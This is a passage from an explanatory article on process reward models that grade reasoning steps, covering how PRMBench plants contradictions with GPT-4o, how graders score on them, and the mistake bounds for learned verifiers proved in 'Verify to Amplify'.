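| 3. 5 + 3 = 9, so she has 9 | no | no | incorrect |
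| 4. She gives 2 away, which leaves 7 | yes | no | incorrect |
| 5. Five friends need 5 apples, so she has enough | yes | yes | incorrect |

Step 4 is locally valid because 9 − 2 = 7, but it is false because Mia has 6 apples left. A grader that checks inferences should pass it, but one that checks facts should reject it. Step 5 passes both tests and still gets the label "incorrect". Anyone correcting the chain would want to know whether a step's inference or its input is wrong, since step 3 needs a new sum and step 4 only needs a new starting number.

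The table shows whether each step follows from just the statements it relies on. The question implies that Mia had 8 apples after buying 3, which contradicts step 3. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so every later step would trivially follow from the question and step 3 together.

### How PRMBench inserts contradictions

*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on 6,216 problems with 83,456 labelled steps. For most of the problems, the researchers gave GPT-4o a correct solution from PRM800K and a description of one kind of error. GPT-4o rewrote the solution to include the error and listed the steps that were now wrong. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and approved more than 92 per cent of the alterations.

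PRMBench has a category called step consistency, which covers contradictions between steps. Its 758 chains average 14.2 steps, of which 1.6 are labelled wrong. The first wrong step comes at about step 9 on average, so PRMBench doesn't label every later step as wrong.

In one example, the task is to find the value of x³ − 2x + 1 given that x² − x − 1 = 0. Step 5 correctly replaces x² with x + 1. The altered step 8 uses x² = x − 1 instead, and step 9 simplifies the result to 0, but the right answer is 2.

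A grader could reject step 8 without noticing that it conflicts with step 5, because x² = x − 1 also contradicts the equation in the question. The altered step also begins with "Incorrectly substitute". If many altered steps contain hints like this, the scores overstate how well graders detect contradictions.

Some labels in PRMBench also depend on whether a step is useful. In another chain, the solution needs a product of sines, but one step gives the formula for a sum of sines. The formula is correct, yet the step is labeled "incorrect". A later step, which correctly states that the sum formula doesn't help to compute the product, has the same label. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking approved both steps, and both approvals count as mistakes on the benchmark.

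### How well graders find them

Song and colleagues tested 14 process reward models and 11 general language models prompted to act as graders. Their main score is, in effect, the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for recognising wrong ones. Random guessing scores about 50.

| Kind of error | Process reward models | Open general models | Proprietary general models | People |
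|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps | 50.5 | 51.0 | 64.6 | 80.2 |
| Circular reasoning | 52.9 | 50.1 | 62.0 | 81.7 |
| False claims | 61.5 | 56.4 | 72.4 | 84.8 |
| Contradictions between steps | 58.1 | 61.2 | 68.6 | 85.0 |
| Rules from the wrong domain | 56.3 | 58.5 | 70.4 | 81.3 |
| Confident false claims | 64.2 | 58.2 | 70.7 | 86.1 |
| Missing conditions | 54.4 | 51.2 | 61.6 | 81.6 |
| Subtle traps | 59.5 | 54.5 | 65.6 | 82.1 |

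Contradictions were about average in difficulty for the process reward models and were the open general models' best category. People scored far higher than any group of models.

The averages hide how often graders miss contradictions. The process reward models caught only 42 per cent of the wrong steps in this category. The best of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 71.1, caught 54.5 per cent of the wrong steps and passed 91.6 per cent of the correct ones. Correct steps are so much more common that this still amounts to about one false alarm per chain, and slightly more than half of its objections were unfounded. GPT-4o caught 74 per cent but raised about two false alarms per chain. (It may also have had an advantage, since it had written the errors.)

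These scores concern the contradicting step, the one GPT-4o altered. In the example with x², a grader gets credit for rejecting step 8 and loses credit for rejecting step 5, which is correct. Graders don't have to identify which earlier step the altered one contradicts. The general models were told to "evaluate each step independently" and return a list of scores, so they had no way to report which two steps conflict. PRMBench therefore shows that graders sometimes find the contradicting step, but not whether they can find the step it contradicts.

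A grader can also be useful without finding wrong steps reliably. Song and colleagues had process reward models choose the best of eight solutions to problems from two mathematics benchmarks. Math-Shepherd chose a right answer 74.3 per cent of the time and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 73.4 per cent, although Math-Shepherd scored 47.0 on PRMBench and the Qwen model 65.5. The most common answer among the eight was right 56.1 per cent of the time. Choosing well among finished solutions is therefore weak evidence that a grader can check individual steps.

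*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports small gains from further training of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its score on contradictions rose from 67.4 to 68.4, and its overall score rose from 65.5 to 67.0. The larger Qwen model had already reached 71.1 on contradictions. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) reports that the larger model also scored higher overall, with 68.2 compared to 66.7 for ActPRM-X, a model built on the smaller one.

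The scores are reproducible. *MedPRMBench* (2026) reports reruns of three process reward models on PRMBench, and each came within 0.1 points of its published result. But none of these figures comes from a 2026 frontier model. General models were already competitive with the best process reward models in 2025, so the figures probably understate what the best current graders can do.

### What "Verify to Amplify" proves

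Balcan and colleagues ask how many mistakes a grader, which they call a verifier, must make while it learns. They assume a set of candidate verifiers, one of which always agrees with an expert. The learner receives chains one at a time. For each, it predicts where the first wrong step is, or that there is none, and the expert then reveals the answer.

A checking model makes a soundness mistake when it places the first error too late and so accepts a faulty step. It makes a completeness mistake when it places the first error too early and so rejects a sound step. Accepting a faulty step is often worse because later steps may build on it, whereas after a wrong rejection the system can ask for another attempt.

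If both kinds of mistake are acceptable, the learner can follow the majority vote of the candidates that have agreed with the expert so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of those candidates. With 1,024 candidates, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one.

A learner that must never accept a faulty step has a harder task, because it has to reject any step that even one remaining candidate rejects. Each wrong rejection may eliminate only one candidate, so in the worst case the learner makes 1,023 mistakes before only the right candidate is left.

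Balcan and colleagues also give a bound for learners that may accept a few faulty steps. For 1,024 candidates it works out as follows:

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Maximum mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 9 or more | 10 |

Allowing one soundness mistake can therefore prevent many wrong rejections. Suppose exactly one chain is faulty and each candidate rejects a different chain. A learner that accepts every chain makes only one mistake, on the faulty chain, and that mistake identifies the correct candidate. A learner that must never accept a faulty chain may wrongly reject all the others before it reaches the faulty one.

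For some tasks, a learner can be sound while making far fewer mistakes. In a river-crossing puzzle, it can keep a list of moves it knows are permitted and reject all others. Each time it wrongly rejects a move, it adds that move to the list, so it makes at most as many mistakes as there are permitted moves.

The "amplify" in the title refers to how a good verifier can improve the results of a weak generator, the model that writes the steps. If a generator has a 30 per cent chance of getting each step right, its chance of getting ten right in a row is about 6 in a million. With a perfect verifier checking each step and up to 20 attempts at each, the chance of finishing correctly is over 99 per cent.

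Balcan and colleagues prove that a system combining a generator with an imperfect learned verifier can still have a low error rate. The system answers "I don't know" when the generator runs out of attempts. The bound on how often it produces a faulty chain depends only on the verifier's soundness mistakes (accepting faulty reasoning), while completeness mistakes (rejecting correct reasoning) make it give up more often.

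The verifier needs to train on chains that its own decisions helped produce. After it wrongly rejects a step, the generator may try something unusual that contains an error. A perfect expert never wrongly rejects a step, so a verifier trained only on records of such an expert working with the generator may have no examples of these errors.

### When the preceding steps conflict

The theory assumes that a verifier can judge each step from the problem and the steps before it. If an earlier step is wrong, the verifier may give any verdict on the later ones. In Mia's chain, it has to reject step 3, but its verdicts on steps 4 and 5 don't matter.

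If the premises are consistent, a perfect verifier also doesn't need to detect contradictions. Valid steps from consistent premises cannot conflict, so if two lines contradict each other, the verifier must already have rejected one of them or an earlier line.

A real grader may miss the false total of 9. If the model later writes, without mentioning the error, that Mia had 8 apples, this correct line contradicts the earlier text. A grader that relies on the earlier text may mark the 8 as wrong, and anyone who follows its verdict will change the correct line instead of the false one.

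Contradictory premises cause a different problem, because a verifier that makes no soundness mistakes can still approve a conclusion that nobody should believe. In the example with the Xs and Ys, a chain can derive X2, quote the premise not-X2 and conclude that the moon is made of cheese. If the expert's standard is classical entailment, every step is correct. Since no earlier step is wrong, the verifier can't ignore the last step and must accept it to be correct.

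The expert could use a stricter standard and reject the claim about the moon. The theory allows this because it only requires that one candidate always agrees with the expert. But the expert then needs a policy for conflicting premises. The yarn problem, for example, has three possible totals, depending on which premise the solver gives up. One annotator might accept any of these totals, while another might reject every chain that doesn't report the conflict. If both supply labels, no candidate can agree with all the labels, and the limits on mistakes no longer hold. Developers should settle on a policy before they collect labels.

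*GPRM* (2026) describes a process reward model that judges each step using the later steps as well as the earlier ones. The model checks whether the step is correct, whether it helps solve the problem and whether later steps use it reasonably. It also uses its own earlier verdicts. In principle, a later contradiction could then count as evidence against an earlier step. But the model can't judge a new step until the generator has written the rest of the solution, which makes it slower for guiding a search.

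### Trained graders and solvers

A trained grader does not compute what the premises entail, so a contradiction need not make it accept everything. Given the nine premises, it could pass Y1 and reject the claim about the moon, whereas a solver whose store contains all nine has to treat the two alike. A grader that also correctly flagged X5 as doubtful would have located the conflict without dependency records or a special logic.

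PRMBench does not show whether graders do this. It reports a single accuracy for all correct steps, whether they come before or after the contradiction. It also doesn't separate later steps that depend on the contradiction from those that don't. A better test would put Y1, X5 and the claim about the moon after the same contradiction and compare the grader's verdicts.

The same feature that protects a trained grader from explosion means that its approval doesn't guarantee that a step is valid. Approval means only that the step resembles steps that had good labels in training. A solver's confirmation does guarantee a valid inference when the premises are consistent, although the translation may be wrong. The theorems of Balcan and colleagues bound the number of mistakes during training, or the average error rate on similar problems, so they cannot certify a particular step.

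A grader may also share the blind spots of the model it checks, especially when both come from the same base model. Voting doesn't remove this risk, because if a judge makes the same mistake every time, the mistake wins the vote. In Balcan and colleagues' terms, the set of candidate verifiers would then not contain a perfect one, so their guarantees would not apply.

There is little evidence on shared errors. PRMBench can't measure them, because Song and colleagues had GPT-4o plant most of its errors rather than collecting mistakes that a generator made by itself. The Fresnel theorem is one example from 2026 of several checkers missing the same error, since every method that Mei and Douglas compared judged the faulty translation faithful. One example can't show how common this is. Researchers could measure that by collecting the mistakes a model makes unprompted, then comparing how many are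 caught by a grader built on the same base model and by a grader built on a different one.
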